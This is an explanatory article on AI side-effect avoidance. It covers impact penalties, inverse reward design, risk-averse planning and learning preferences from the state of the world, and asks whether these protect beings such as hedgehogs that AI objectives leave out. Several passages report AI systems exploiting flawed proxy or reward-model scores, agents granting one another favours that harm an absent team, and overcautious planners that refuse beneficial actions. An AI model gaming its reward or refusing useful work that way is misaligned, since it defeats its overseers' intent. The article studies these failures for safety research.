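# Preserving the status quo as a safeguard for moral considerations an AI does not represent

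## What is the bet on leaving the world as it is?

People who build an AI system have to tell it, or let it learn, what counts as a good result. What it is given will be incomplete, and it can't weigh what was left out. One proposed safeguard is to preserve the status quo, meaning the present state of the world and the processes already under way in it. Designers would make the AI cautious about large or unfamiliar changes, on the assumption that the world already contains much of what the AI's values omit. Researchers have developed this idea mostly in small simulated worlds, and mostly with human preferences in mind. Whether it also protects things that matter morally, such as the interests of animals, is a separate question.

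In this literature, a side effect is a change the AI causes that is not part of its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard example, a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going straight through is the most effective route. The designer could add a penalty for toppled vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such thing in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a real case in Florida, where a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal feces and kept going, smearing the mess around the house.

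Robotic lawn mowers present a similar case, in which the obstacle is an animal. European hedgehogs are in decline in several western European countries and increasingly live close to people. They are active at night, when some garden owners run their mowers. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, ran 19 models into the bodies of hedgehogs that had died in rehabilitation centres. Only some models injured the carcasses. Apart from a single incident, the machines had to touch the animal to detect it. An earlier test of 18 models, *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, also found that an encounter can injure or kill a hedgehog, depending on the model, but did not determine how often encounters happen.

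The parallel holds even if a mower doesn't maximize a reward in any technical sense. Its task is to keep grass short, and nothing in the design of the harmful models represents a hedgehog's interest in avoiding injury. In August, ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported that towns and districts in the German state of Hesse have responded by banning robotic mowing at night. The bans are sensible, but they came from outside the machine, for one species, after people had noticed the problem. A general safeguard would have to cover omissions that nobody has noticed yet.

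### States, features and weights

The technical work describes such cases in a common vocabulary. A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, where the vase is, whether the vase is intact. An action takes the world from one state to another, often with some element of chance. A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, such as the number of broken vases. A reward function scores states, and the AI tries to choose the actions that will collect the highest total. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, and Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, both use a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

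R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Here fᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and wᵢ is the weight the reward function puts on it. The function multiplies the value of each aspect of the situation by how much that aspect counts, then adds up the results.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box, loses 1 point for each second it takes, and gives broken vases a weight of 0. The route round a vase takes five seconds and scores 5. The route through it takes four seconds and scores 6, so the robot breaks the vase to save a second. If a broken vase had a weight of −20, the scores would be 5 and −14, and the robot would go round. An AI that gives the vase zero weight will break it for any gain at all, which is why Amodei and colleagues warn of major disruptions for the sake of "even a tiny advantage".

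The proxy reward is the reward function the AI actually receives. The true reward would score situations as they ought to be scored. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues equate the true reward with what the designer wants, and Shah and colleagues equate it with what the person living in the environment wants. This makes little difference for vases but may matter a great deal for hedgehogs, because an owner who likes to mow at night may want exactly what the mower does. An unmodeled moral feature is something that matters morally but has no place in the values the AI works with. It can be missing from the proxy reward, the designer's wishes, or both.

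### Four ways to leave something out

Omissions differ in how deep they go, and a remedy for a shallow one may do nothing for a deeper one.

Sometimes the AI represents a feature, but the reward function gives it no weight, or a weight that nobody has checked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulated grid, Lavaland, in which a robot crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. In the simpler versions, the robot has an indicator for lava, but the training map contains no lava, so any weight on that indicator would have led to the same behavior in training. The weight therefore carries no information about what the designer wants. Once someone notices the gap, it is easy to fix, because the AI already has the concept and needs only the right weight.

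A harder version of Lavaland removes the indicator. Each type of terrain produces its own spread of readings across 50 dimensions. The designer has only grass, dirt and target in mind, and lava appears as readings unlike those of the training terrain. Nobody has named lava, but the AI can still detect the difference in its raw observations. Similarly, a hedgehog on a lawn appears in a camera image whether or not a programmer wrote a "hedgehog" feature. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) accordingly uses features that the software learns for itself, where earlier work relied on handwritten ones.

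The mowers in the tests by Rasmussen and colleagues had no camera vision. A machine that registers only a bump cannot tell a hedgehog from a flowerpot, whatever weights its objective uses, because what matters is missing from its description of the world. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar trace side effects to gaps in the agent's model of its environment as well as in its objective. A better objective cannot make up for a gap in the model, because it cannot refer to something the model lacks. In a borderline case, the model contains the relevant information but the objective cannot express it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland encoded its terrains as red, green and blue color values, probably none of the reward functions available to the robot would represent the true reward well. The color values would contain the information needed, but a weighted sum of them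 could not express the true reward.

An AI can also observe everything relevant and still leave someone out. A mower with an excellent camera might recognize hedgehogs reliably and register their injuries. But if its makers drew its values entirely from the wishes of garden owners, it would not treat a hedgehog as a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally in their own right. Better sensors would not fix this, and neither would asking the designer, if the designer does not count hedgehogs. Excluded beings are moral patients whose interests have no weight in an AI's values. They are easy to overlook in the technical papers, which are mostly about what some human wants. Amodei and colleagues come closer than most to including them when they describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for not harming the interests of others. They write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's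 no need to avoid it," so which side effects an AI should avoid depends largely on who belongs to "everyone".

### The frame problem and its moral cousin

The difficulty of listing everything that should stay the same long predates machine learning. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to state in formal logic what an action changes without also writing out everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for the effect of painting an object and one for the effect of moving it. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules establish that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its color. Closing such gaps one at a time takes nearly as many extra rules as there are action-property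 pairs. Logicians instead turned to a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The frame problem in its technical form is now more or less solved.

Amodei and colleagues noted the resemblance to side effects in a footnote. Shah and colleagues explain that a designer will usually remember to specify the task but may forget to specify what the robot should not do. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into one part for the task and one for how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. The environment part is much easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything that can happen beyond the task. They regard a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the environment part.

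The analogy is limited because the law of inertia is a default about what will happen, whereas the safeguard is a default about what ought to happen. Good reasons to predict that the object will stay blue are not reasons to think blue is the right color. The safeguard therefore needs a separate reason to value the status quo, which the premises below are meant to provide.

Penalties of this kind are still being developed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes an existing one and replaces its fixed strength with one that adjusts during operation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents built on language models granted one another favors that could damage the work of an absent team. A side-effect penalty cut the rate of harm in favors designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favors the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

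### Three premises

A designer who relies on the status quo is betting that caution will protect omitted values even though nobody can say which values those are. The bet needs three things to be true:

1. The present state already holds much of what matters.
2. Large or unfamiliar changes are likelier to damage omitted values than to improve them.
3. An AI can detect a change that it cannot evaluate.

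Shah and colleagues support the claim about the present state by observing that we tend to forget the preferences that our surroundings already satisfy. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to the purple door and does not think to mention the vase, which is already intact. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give three reasons why the course of the world without an AI agent reflects human preferences. Past human activity may have improved the world, continuing activity may keep pushing it toward desirable states, and evolution fitted human preferences to conditions on Earth, such as the level of oxygen in the air, which nobody chose.

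These reasons concern human preferences. The evolutionary reason also applies to hedgehogs up to a point, since they too evolved to suit surroundings of some kind. The reasons from human activity hardly apply to them, because people design gardens for themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues list garden netting and rodenticide among the suspected causes of the hedgehog's decline. How much of what matters the present state contains may therefore depend heavily on whose interests we consider, and it may already harm some beings.

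The claim about change depends largely on the claim about the present. Amodei and colleagues reason that because the environment is already fairly good by our lights, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. The danger depends on what is random. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a humanoid robot. If it runs on an untrained neural network, it will fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal will do all in its power to reach outcomes that may look nothing like the world we know. On this account, the dangerous changes are those a competent agent makes in pursuit of an objective that leaves things out. But Marklund and colleagues assume in their model that the present world is much more valuable than the rearranged one, and they measure value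 by the designer's standards. Someone who thinks certain beings are treated badly at present has no reason to accept the same gap in value for those beings.

Preserving the status quo can be turned into a method because an AI can detect a change without evaluating it. A robot can avoid breaking a vase without knowing that vases are valuable, as long as it registers that something would be different. Stuart Armstrong, in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, complains that this makes side-effect penalties too "syntactic". They encode "don't move too far from a baseline", whereas he would like the AI to work out which side effects are undesirable, and to what extent. He also worries about excess caution, and gives the example of a surgical AI with a motive to hurt its patients so that their pain after an operation stays at the usual level. Lindner and colleagues describe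 a chemical plant whose AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Although the AI measures the waste correctly, the penalty favors the worse reaction, which produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless.

Measuring change requires first choosing what to measure. Amodei and colleagues remark that a spinning fan is an unchanging part of the room under one description and constantly changing under another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty for the law of inertia with a deliberately silly concept. He called any particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so flipping the switch changes every particle in the universe. Nobody would include fridgeons in a robot's list of features, but somebody has to choose the features, and a penalty computed from the list cannot account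 for a value that was left out.

### What counts as familiar

Three families of methods put the bet into practice. Inverse reward design treats the designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, and has the AI plan cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. Other methods infer what people cared about from the state in which they left the world. Side-effect penalties lower the reward in proportion to the distance between the actual state and a baseline, usually the state that would have come about if the AI had done nothing.

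Something can be familiar by one of these standards and unfamiliar by another. Suppose a mower trained in daylight on empty lawns meets its first hedgehog at night and can sense the animal before hitting it. The hedgehog is new compared with the training environment, which is a reason for caution. The world as people left it is less help, because a garden whose owner has always mowed at night is poor evidence that the owner cares about hedgehogs. An injury is a change from what would have happened if the mower had stayed in its dock, so a penalty applies as long as some feature registers the injury. But if the hedgehog is already tangled in a garden net, freeing it is also a change, and a penalty based only on the size of the change counts against the rescue.

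## How does inverse reward design avoid the unfamiliar?

People who write a reward function usually have particular situations in mind, and they check the AI's behavior in those. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, and have the AI interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. For example, a reward function that produced good mowing on empty lawns is strong evidence of what the designer wants there, but it may be no evidence of what the designer wants when a hedgehog is in the grass.

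"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a proxy reward to interpreting ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" normally concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the AI interprets the proxy reward by considering which other proxies the designer could have written.

### From the proxy to the true reward

The method rests on a simple model of the designer. Every possible proxy would make the robot behave in some way in the training environment, and that behavior would earn a certain amount of true reward. The more it earns, the likelier the designer is to choose that proxy:

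P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by a robot following the proxy)

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy reward. When β is zero, the designer picks at random, and when it is high, the designer almost always picks the best proxy. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy the designer wrote.

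Suppose there are only two proxies, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. Under one hypothesis about the true reward, the dirt route is worth 6 and the grass route 4. Under a second hypothesis, these values are swapped. With β at 1, if the first hypothesis is true, the designer writes the dirt proxy with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 88%. If the second is true, the probability is about 12%. If the AI initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely, seeing the dirt proxy makes it about 88% confident in the first.

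The AI may also be uncertain about lava, whose weight could be −10, 0 or +10. The training map has no lava, so this weight adds nothing to either route's value, and the routes are still worth 6 and 4. The designer's choice is therefore equally likely under all three weights and gives the AI no evidence about which is right. The AI remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, provided its initial beliefs about lava did not depend on its beliefs about dirt and grass.

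Calculating the probabilities exactly takes a lot of computation, because the AI has to add up the results for every proxy the designer might have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a limited sample of proxies. In the other, the AI works out how a robot following the proxy would behave in training, then treats that behavior as if it had watched an expert demonstrate it β times. The second shortcut shows that the method uses the proxy only as evidence about good behavior in the training environment.

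### Crossing the lava

Uncertainty alone does not make an AI careful. Suppose the reward weight is −1 for each dirt step and −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, for each lava step. The short path to the target has three dirt steps and one lava step, and a detour has eight dirt steps.

| Lava weight | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | +7 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
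| Worst case | −13 | −8 |

A planner that maximizes average reward across the possible reward functions crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to planning with a single averaged reward function, which wastes the effort of tracking uncertainty. They instead use risk-averse planning, which takes the detour. The AI samples reward functions from those it still considers possible and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

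Whether the AI avoids the lava depends heavily on the worst weight it allows for something unfamiliar. If the possible weights were −4, 0 and +4, the worst case for the short path would be −7, and even the risk-averse planner would cross. Someone has to choose the range of weights before the AI has seen any lava.

The robot would also go round a pot of gold if its reward weight were as unknown as the lava's, because none of the numbers would change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and give the gold example themselves. The method does not account for whether new things tend to be good or bad, and it gives up the good ones to be safe from the bad ones. Whether that is sensible depends on whether unfamiliar things are mostly harmful or beneficial, which inverse reward design cannot determine.

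### Worst compared with what?

Unlike averaging, worst-case planning can also choose a different plan depending on the zero point from which the AI measures features. Moving the zero point adds the same amount to every plan's score under any one reward function, which should make no difference to which plan is best. But the AI is unsure how much each feature is worth, and the amount added differs between the possible reward functions, so the plan with the best worst case can change.

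In the lava example, the choice of zero point determines which path the robot takes, even though its knowledge stays the same. If the detour is the zero point, the short path scores −5, +5 or +15 relative to it, depending on the lava weight. The worst case is −5, so the robot keeps to the detour. If the short path is the zero point, the detour scores +5, −5 or −15. Its worst case is −15, so the robot drives across the lava. With two options, the AI chooses the reference unless the other option is better under every reward function it thinks possible.

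*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023), a paper on choosing policies from incomplete data, distinguishes three goals that a cautious decision maker might have. One is to do as well as possible in the worst case. Another is to maximize the worst-case gain over a baseline, which suits someone who wants to improve safely on a status quo policy. A third is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved had the truth been known. Applied to the lava, they disagree:

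| Rule | Short path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | −13 | −8 | Detour |
| Worst-case gain over the detour | −5 | 0 | Detour |
| Worst-case gain over the short path | 0 | −15 | Short path |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 5 | 15 | Short path |

Under the regret rule, the agent crosses the lava because missing a pot of gold counts as a loss. So uncertainty about lava isn't enough to make the agent avoid it. Avoidance also depends on the choice of what to treat as the safe option.

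Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three reference points. The first is the initial state, which then scores zero under every possible reward function. This is the most direct form of the status quo safeguard, because it makes the AI stay where it is, or try to, when it is very uncertain. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and the detour is closed, leaving only the short path. The worst case for that path is now −3 and standing still scores 0, so the robot stands still. The second reference point is the average behavior that the proxy produced in training, so the AI falls back on behaving much as it did then. The third adjusts for how much reward the available routes offer overall under each candidate reward function, which favors routes that compare well with the alternatives.

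### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in their Lavaland grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with one that combined inverse reward design and risk-averse planning, counting the runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

In the easier conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain. When one of these indicated lava, the cautious robot reliably went around the lava, because the training map had not determined that indicator's weight. In another condition, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor's readings for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target, so a robot that took the proxy reward literally could drive into lava to collect the reward. The cautious robot had no reason to trust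 one sensor over the other, so it headed for a target on which both agreed.

The harder conditions had no indicators, only the 50-dimensional readings. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward function directly to 1,000 sample readings. Many such functions fit the three known terrains about equally well but disagree about lava. The worst of them gave lava a low reward, so the robot kept away from it. The results were close to those with a lava indicator. In the other version, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method, including inverse reward design, did much worse here. The classifier had to give lava one of its three labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

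The result on raw readings is encouraging for unmodeled moral features, because the robot avoided lava without anyone having to anticipate it. The classifier result is a warning, because a mower whose vision system sorts everything into grass, path and obstacle would put a hedgehog in one of those categories and lose much of the evidence that the animal was unfamiliar before planning began.

The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake, entering lava. A robot that never moved would have made no such mistake, and the map had no gold for an overcautious robot to miss.

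Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several versions of the planner. The largest difference came from whether the AI looked for the worst reward function once for the whole route or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst features of several reward functions into a scenario that none of them describes. It also worked better. A search over the whole route needs a single function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, and the AI's limited sample might not include one.

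Of the three reference points, the average behavior from training did best. *Inverse Reward Design* attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps. The test map had one new terrain, but the robot could usually still find a route like those it knew. The paper predicts that the right reference point will vary with the situation.

### What the method takes on trust

The AI can only be cautious about reward functions it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method cannot be expected to work well unless these include the true reward function or something close to it. If none of the functions considered penalizes a certain harm, the worst case will not include that harm.

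The method also assumes that the proxy works well in the training environment. Suppose there had been hedgehogs on the training lawns, and the designer was satisfied with a mower that ran them over. Under the method, this would be evidence that the designer doesn't care about hedgehogs, which might well be true. This kind of caution therefore doesn't protect against harms that were familiar from training.

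Finally, the model treats a designer's mistakes as independent, but designers may forget the same thing every time, and so may all their colleagues. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward function for each, and the AI combines them as evidence about one true reward. This makes the designer's work easier, but if the designer overlooks animals in every environment, including those that contain them, each new reward function makes the AI more confident in the same error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes to future work.

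### Asking the designer

The robot could ask what the gold is worth instead of avoiding it forever. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a reward function into a series of questions. In its example, Alice is programming an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. When the assistant chooses a $6 flight with a stopover, she adds a penalty for stopovers. It then picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the next time the assistant shops, it buys one because it is cheaper.

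Inverse reward design alone would not have helped much, because Alice's final reward function shows only that the nonstop flight was best. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would result in buying the $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her preference for the second shows that she minds flying at night.

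In tests with simulated designers, an AI that asked as few as five small questions of this kind made better decisions in new environments than one using the original method. The AI learned more when it chose its questions for how much the answers would reveal. However, it planned with the average of its beliefs, so the gains came from learning rather than caution. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was. The questions help with features that were present in that environment but did not affect the outcome.

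The designer has to see lava to learn about it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches a large collection of environments for the one from which the AI would learn most about the true reward, then shows it to the designer, who revises the reward function. In the paper's experiments, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane. One environment the search found, a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, looked easy but led the car to crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, this way of choosing environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than choosing at random or picking the most crowded scenes. The method works best if the collection includes everything the car will meet later. The car can still fail in ways nobody anticipated if the real roads are drastically different, as He and Dragan warn.

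*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the human with risk-averse planning. The AI collects new environments in batches as it encounters them, asks the human about each batch, and acts cautiously in the meantime. When Liampas introduced new features with every batch, the AI needed about 40 updates of its beliefs to reach the best possible performance. Early on, the variance of its rewards was almost half that of a planner that ignored risk.

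While the AI was unsure, its caution kept its routes close to the starting point, and they earned much less reward. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and describes an extreme form, in which an AI chooses a harmful action because its result is certain, while the result of every helpful action is uncertain. For example, if one action is sure to score −5 and another is equally likely to score −7, +3 or +13, a worst-case planner picks the first, even though the second is better by 8 points on average. Preferring well-understood options is therefore a good policy only when those options are tolerable.

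Asking questions can also make excluded beings less safe. A mower that meets its first hedgehog and doesn't know how much weight to give the animal may go round it. If the mower asks an owner who does not care about hedgehogs, it learns that the weight is about zero and drives on. The question has worked as intended, but it has replaced the mower's general caution with the owner's opinion. Some pessimistic agents defer to a human mentor when they are unsure, and a mentor can disregard the same beings.

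### How much caution is enough?

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to treating every unfamiliar patch of red floor as possible lava. A self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a robot vacuum that comes across a new floor pattern can probably carry on. Their method balances the average reward against the average over the worst part of the distribution, and a setting determines how much each counts. In the lava example, if the worst part is defined as the worst third, the two routes tie at −8 when both averages count equally. If the overall average counts for more, the robot crosses the red floor.

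This is a sensible improvement for someone who knows the stakes, but the AI may be wrong about them. The vacuum cleaner that smeared animal feces around a house was also doing a job that seemed low-risk. And if the person who sets the level of caution considers only harm to the owner, they will not raise it to prevent harm to an excluded being.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to tell when caution is not enough. They consider all the reward functions that fit the available feedback, choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, and report that loss. For planning problems, they measure loss as regret. If the robot must pick one of the two routes across Lavaland, it crosses, and its largest possible regret is 5. When the largest possible loss is too high for the purpose, they recommend collecting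 more feedback or accepting weaker guarantees. An AI that could report this number would at least let people know how little their instructions had settled. The number would still leave out any loss that none of the candidate reward functions represents.

### Worst cases in larger systems

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply similar reasoning well beyond small grids in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start with a reference policy, meaning an existing way of behaving. They assume that the true reward correlates to a certain degree with the proxy in the situations that policy visits, and they train the AI against the worst reward function that fits this assumption. In situations the reference policy never visits, nothing constrains the true reward, so it could be arbitrarily bad, just as with lava. Elsewhere, the worst case is the proxy reward minus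 a penalty that grows as the AI's behavior departs from the reference policy. The AI stays near the existing way of behaving because it is trained for the worst case, though the researchers didn't set out to value that behavior for its own sake.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on proxy rewards that omitted values. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the proxy left out the political cost that the true reward included. In a traffic simulation, the proxy scored vehicles' speed, while the true reward scored commuting time. They trained one version of their method on the assumption that the true reward was a weighted sum of the proxy's features, and another without that assumption. They then evaluated both against worst-case rewards built from the true features, some of which neither version had seen in training. The version without the assumption lost very little, while the other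 did noticeably worse. They had introduced the assumption because considering every possible reward function can make an AI too cautious. Narrowing the possibilities makes the AI more useful but weakens its protection against whatever the proxy's features omit.

In language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to score answers. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that choosing answers by the best estimate of such a reward can fail, however much data there is, if the data cover some answers poorly. Lowering the estimated scores of poorly covered answers avoids this failure under the same conditions. Their proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't extend to missing features.

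Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied the idea to a small language model. The model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. As the number of answers grew, the reward model more often picked strange answers that scored well but were wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and subtracted a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction was poor. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy with 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. On harder reasoning tasks unlike those the second network had learned from, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did best, at 22.1%.

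So familiarity can be a better guide than a badly mistaken proxy. But it helps only to the extent that the model's typical answers are good, much as preserving the status quo helps only to the extent that the status quo is good.

Staying close to familiar behavior during training isn't always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data made reasoning models exploit flaws in the reward more when they later learned from new experience.

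Another common approach is to train several reward models and use either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes both rules. Combining scores conservatively can substantially reduce the exploitation of flaws in the reward models. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cautions that models with only nominal differences, such as different random starting points, may still make the same errors. If all the models learned from people who overlook the same animals, they may all give no penalty for harming those animals. Then neither the lowest score nor the disagreement penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid that harm.

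## What can an AI learn about values from the state of the world?

People act in their surroundings long before a robot arrives, so Shah and colleagues treat the state in which the robot finds those surroundings as evidence of what people want. For example, Alice might forget to mention a vase when she instructs a robot. If the vase is fragile and stands where people walk, but is still intact, she has probably been taking care not to break it. This evidence requires no extra effort from her, unlike answering a robot's questions, and it covers the things she is most likely to leave out of her instructions.

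### An intact vase as evidence

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. She had two equally short routes, and one of them led over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she was equally likely to take either, so the vase had a 0.5 chance of surviving. If she does care, she almost certainly took the safe route, but people slip, so call it 0.95. A robot that starts with even odds applies Bayes' rule:

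P(cares | intact) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Finding the vase intact after one crossing is weak evidence that Alice cares about it. After ten independent crossings, the vase has about a 0.6 chance of being intact if she cares and about a 0.001 chance if she doesn't, so finding it intact raises the robot's probability that she cares from 0.5 to about 0.998. If nobody enters the room, the vase will be intact whether or not Alice cares, and the probability stays at 0.5.

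An intact object is evidence of care only to the extent that someone might have broken it. The ten crossings also have to be independent. If Alice always walks the same way out of habit, the last nine add very little evidence.

### Summing over possible pasts

The robot never saw Alice cross the room. The algorithm that Shah and colleagues developed, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, therefore takes into account every history that could have ended in the state the robot observes. For a given set of reward weights θ, the probability of the observed state s₀ is a sum over those histories:

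P(s₀ | θ) = Σ [ P(starting state) × Π P(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action) ]

The sum runs over the histories and the product over the steps in each one. The last factor describes how the world works, for instance that stepping on a vase breaks it. The factor before it models Alice, who, like the designer in inverse reward design, is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings. In the example above, a weight of about −2.9 on a broken vase would make the safe route 19 times as likely as the other, which gives the probability of 0.95.

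The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely. It starts with a guess and uses it to calculate the probability of each history that could have led to that state. It then raises the weights of features that are more common in those histories than expected under the guess, and lowers the others. A prior belief that weights are moderate keeps them from growing without limit. Without it, observing a single intact vase would drive the weight on broken vases toward minus infinity, since a harsher penalty for breaking vases always makes an intact vase slightly more likely.

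### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated grids where the task reward usually left out something Alice cared about. They compared it with following the task reward alone and with two penalties. One penalized any difference in features from the robot's starting state. The other, relative reachability, penalized making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

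| Environment | Task reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train included in the task | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
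| Batteries, train left out of the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot broke the train immediately, because a broken train's position stops changing. The inference algorithm gave no weight to the train's position, because the position didn't help to explain the observed state. It gave a negative weight to breaking the train.

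In the apple environment, the robot has no task. It finds two apples in a basket that used to be empty and infers that Alice wants apples picked, so it picks more. Neither penalty can produce this behavior, since both only discourage change.

In the battery environment, a train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. Alice began with two batteries and has put one in the train. Both penalties count using the second battery as a harmful side effect. The inference algorithm inferred that Alice wants the train to keep running, and the robot delivered the battery. But it also inferred that she doesn't want batteries, because either preference explains the missing battery about as well. The mistake was harmless here because both preferences led to the same behavior, but it could do harm elsewhere. People use up fuel, timber and money to get other things, and a robot that saw only the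 shrinking supplies might infer that people wanted to get rid of them.

The last vase stands far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Its survival is therefore not evidence that Alice cared about it, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot walked over the vase. Both penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did. This failure may matter more than the successes for values that nobody thought to specify, since some of those values will concern things that people have never had occasion to damage.

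The table isn't a fair comparison of the methods, and Shah and colleagues don't present it as one. They designed each environment to show a particular property of the algorithm, and they tuned the balance between the task reward and the rest of the objective for every method.

### An uncertain past

In these tests, the robot knew where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues instead made every starting state equally likely, the robot behaved much as before but improved by avoiding the distant vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have led over the vase, so the unbroken vase became evidence that she cared about it.

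The robot was safer when it didn't know the starting state, but partly by accident. If Alice never went near the vase, the robot was wrong to infer that she had taken care to avoid breaking it. Still, the result is useful because it suggests that a robot should consider many possible pasts before concluding that nobody cares about something. Not knowing the starting state also removed a slight preference for carpets, which the algorithm had inferred only because the usual routes to the door crossed them.

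The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain her one or two steps, and it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what not to do, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care, but its estimates of what Alice wants done get worse. Someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much. In the battery environment, an assumed history of 100 steps means Alice waited until the 98th step to supply the battery, which hardly any preference would explain.

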